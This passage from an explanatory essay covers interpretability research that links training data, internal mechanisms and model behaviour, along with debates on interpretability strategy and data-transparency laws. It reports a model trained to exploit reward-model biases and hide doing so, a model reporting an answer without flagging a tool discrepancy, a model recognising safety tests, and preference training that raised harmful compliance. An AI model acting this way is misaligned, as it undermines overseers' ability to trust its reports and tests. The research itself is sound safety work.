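
where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Nothing in this objective rewards a true description, or even a readable one. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and by penalising the verbaliser for moving far from its starting point. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

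In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that plausibly suggested it. The user later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five transcripts, and in each the model switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

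The model seemed to infer the user's "real" first language from very weak clues. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. To predict such a response, a model has to infer the original language from traces in the translation. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

Too much Russian training text or a fault in the software that generates replies could also have explained the Russian replies. The internal evidence narrowed the search to examples that teach a model to guess where a user comes from. The search could have found nothing, so finding such examples supports the explanation. But large datasets contain many oddities, so a match does not prove that these examples caused the switching. To show that they did, someone would have to correct the translations, retrain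 the model and see whether the switching stops.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. They took the description of the activation at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

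### Choosing an explanation and a remedy

Internal evidence can also separate explanations that call for different remedies. In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. It might have been hiding the tool's result or relying on an answer it had already worked out. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. A circuit trace, made with a separate method, also found that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's. A developer who accepts this account would look for training examples about when to trust a tool, and have less reason to look for ones that reward concealment.

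A good account of a behaviour's origin should also predict what the model will do on new prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that Marks and colleagues had built to test such accounts. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. If the model had picked up only 47 separate habits, we would not expect it to act on the other five, but it should act on them if it does whatever it has learned that reward models prefer.

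Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator various tools and asked it to find the root cause. With descriptions of the model's activations, it could succeed without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the investigator could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it did well by searching alone, and the descriptions added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it did worse because it mostly looked in the later stages, and the descriptions helped. These results support a modest claim for joint analysis, that evidence from inside the model is most useful when investigators don't know where in the data to look. The test somewhat favoured the descriptions, because the verbaliser that produced them started as a copy of the model and so had also learned from the invented documents.

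*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Its system finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. Investigators with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than those who only read the transcript. The two results are compatible, because a transcript contains many clues about how the prompt affected the answer but few about which training documents influenced it. But the comparison weakens the general claim that looking inside a model improves predictions.

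The mediation calculation helps a developer choose between correcting the data, changing the training procedure and steering the finished model. In the flattery example, holding the praise feature at its old level removes at most 40% of the increase. Removing the other 60% requires changing the data or searching for further mechanisms. Correcting the data is attractive when the responsible examples are few and easy to recognise, as the mistranslated pairs were. It is less promising when many parts of a dataset teach the same trait, as in Google DeepMind's experiments with filtered training answers.

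### Errors, costs and blind spots

Multiplying the estimated effects of the links also compounds their errors. If the estimates for two links are each uncertain by 25% and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about 35%. If both are 25% too high, the product is 56% too high. Coverage also shrinks with each link. If a set of features accounts for 70% of a change in behaviour, and the documents a researcher has found account for 70% of the change in those features, the whole chain accounts for about half the change in behaviour, provided the gaps are unrelated.

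Each link already involves approximations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a model's activations with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Replacing activations at several layers, as a study of whole circuits requires, could make the predictions worse still. On the data side, Barez and colleagues' list of unsolved problems in attribution includes approximation errors that build up over training and differences between runs. One response they describe is to estimate how the data affect the distribution of outputs across runs, but this does not explain any single run.

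Smaller effects also need more repeated runs to measure. For a given relative precision, the number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An indirect effect of 0.2 therefore needs about six times as many runs as a total effect of 0.5, if the variation between runs is the same. Experimenters can avoid much of this extra training by blocking the mechanism in the same models after training, but that does not test whether the data could have produced the behaviour by another route during training.

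Tools for reading activations require additional compute, both to train and to run. The reinforcement learning stage for an autoencoder on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The autoencoder's verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

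Joint studies also need a mechanism to measure, which favours mechanisms that researchers already understand. Induction heads are a popular subject partly because researchers can find them with a simple test on repeated tokens. In the investigation of the Haiku model, the sparse autoencoder had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known biases. An autoencoder that writes descriptions is less restricted, but its output can depend on the layer it is trained on. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the Haiku model did not mention reward models, while those from a layer just before the middle did. Researchers also cannot tell from such descriptions which algorithm a model uses, and the descriptions may miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

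Most complete data interventions use small models or short fine-tuning runs. When the pretraining data are not public, researchers have to search a substitute dataset, as Vetter and colleagues did with an open collection of web documents. Models built for experiments may also be unusually easy to explain, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave obvious traces of its subject in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removes most of these traces.

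Finally, each link is many-to-one. Different texts can build the same mechanism, and, as the work on non-unique circuits showed, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. If three mechanisms fit a behaviour and four kinds of text could have built each one, there are twelve possible histories. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for explanations that a given set of tests cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A new kind of intervention can likewise rule out some of the twelve histories, but it usually leaves more than one.

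### How much explanation is enough?

Researchers disagree about how much of the chain anyone needs to understand. On the pragmatic view, the problem of the Russian replies is solved once correcting the data stops them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The team's methods need not involve a model's internals.

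Researchers who take a pragmatic approach to interpretability prefer evidence that a simple method works. When safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 became hard to interpret because the model could tell that it was being tested, Anthropic researchers steered against this awareness and measured how the model behaved without it. They did not need to explain how the model recognises a test. Nanda discusses the case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), as an influence on his team's thinking. However, as Joshi and colleagues point out, success on a chosen task does not by itself show when the method will stop working.

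Advocates of complete reverse-engineering worry most about failures that no chosen task covers. A partial explanation of a model cannot rule out a hidden mechanism for deception, so on this view strong assurances require a complete explanation. For the Russian replies, they would want to know every step from an odd phrase in the prompt to the choice of language. Barez and colleagues describe a programme by Gao (2025) that would work towards complete explanations through gradually stricter tests of features and circuits. Gao accepts that current tools are far from adequate.

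The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses work by the company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. But the post notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this applies to their models, whose architectures are secret. A model whose average loss rises only slightly can also fail completely on rare prompts, where a dangerous mechanism might operate.

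Anthropic used to be the most prominent supporter of full understanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was giving more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving practical enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

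Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the old goal. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Researchers also need to establish the causes of several incidents of misbehaviour. The new priorities include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will affect alignment, so the team is partly moving towards studying the links between data, mechanism and behaviour. It has given up on a complete description of the middle of the chain, at least as its main focus.

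Developmental researchers think the training process itself needs a theory. They would ask when the habit of guessing a user's language appeared, and whether the same examples would have had less effect earlier or later. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a 2026 research agenda, proposes predicting a model's underlying traits from information about its training alone, then predicting its behaviour from those traits, which would avoid having to examine each new model. This approach assumes that a few interpretable traits summarise how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and that relations learned from some models will hold for others. Subliminal learning would be hard to predict this way, because training on the same lists of numbers can produce a trait in one model but not in another.

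Others would rather work on the data and leave the mechanisms alone. Developers control the data directly, and they can test a change by retraining without first deciding what a feature means. A simple program comparing the language of each prompt with that of its response could have found the mistranslated examples without access to activations. But developers have to know what to check for. Nobody had thought to run the language comparison, and nobody reading lists of numbers would find a preference for owls in them. A data experiment also does not show whether a behaviour has gone or has only become harder to trigger.

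Simon and colleagues propose another approach, learning mechanics. It would be a mathematical theory of training that predicts broad quantities, such as average performance or the overall geometry of a model's representations, from first principles. They cite one success, a rule for scaling a network's parameters and updates with its width. Under this rule, the best learning rate for a narrow transformer is almost the best for a much wider one, so developers can tune the rate on small models. For data, the equivalent might be a formula for how many mistranslated examples it takes to change a model of a given size.

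The theory's proponents expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology. Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions in activation space and that a computation is confined to a few components, and the theory could establish when these assumptions hold. But its proponents accept that it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. For example, it might predict how quickly a model learns a regularity in its data without showing that what the model has learned is a guess about the user's first language. The proposal is also at an early stage, and developers still make little use of theory when they train models.

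These positions differ mainly on which errors are tolerable. A team that has to fix a fault this month can accept an explanation that covers half the effect if the fix works, but that explanation is of little use to someone who has to certify that a model contains no hidden mechanism. Joint analysis is best suited to cases between these two, where a behaviour is serious enough to justify the work and specific enough to trace.

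### What closed data prevent

Anthropic's researchers could check their hypothesis about the Russian replies because they had the training data. Outsiders with only the finished parameters could in principle have formed the same hypothesis, but they could not have tested it by looking for the training examples, correcting them and retraining the model. They also could not have gone back to an earlier checkpoint to see when the replies began.

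*How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes a study of preference training in Olmo 3, a fully open model. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It improved Olmo 3's general abilities but made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when they came as part of a story. Goodfire's researchers traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. They then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the harm and keep the other gains.

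They also predicted changes in behaviour before a full training run, including some that few people would think to test for. One group of examples made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The study needed the individual preference pairs, the checkpoints from before and after preference training, and instructions for repeating the run, not just a description of the dataset.

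Disclosure laws mostly require descriptions of training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Will Orr, 2026) reviews the rules in California and the European Union. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they contain personal, copyrighted or synthetic material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

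Such summaries can help a copyright holder or a customer ask better questions. They can also tell a researcher that a developer used synthetic data, which matters when studying inherited traits. But early disclosures have been vague. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which would describe many models. Neither law requires a developer to release the documents, their order or the checkpoints. A summary could therefore comply fully with either law and still omit everything needed to find a batch of mistranslated prompts.

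Developers have reasons to disclose little. Copyright lawsuits make detailed disclosure risky, and xAI has argued that California's law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Orr doubts that longer lists of a dataset's contents would create accountability, because they do not explain why a developer collected some texts and filtered out others. Those decisions also matter for research on mechanisms, because they determine which texts the model never saw.

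Developers can allow outside checks without publishing everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' automated investigator worked partly by searching the training data. A developer could offer approved researchers a similar search service, and run selected retraining experiments for them, without handing over the documents. With search alone, an outsider could look for English prompts with Russian answers, but the developer would still have to retrain the model without those examples to show that they caused the Russian replies.
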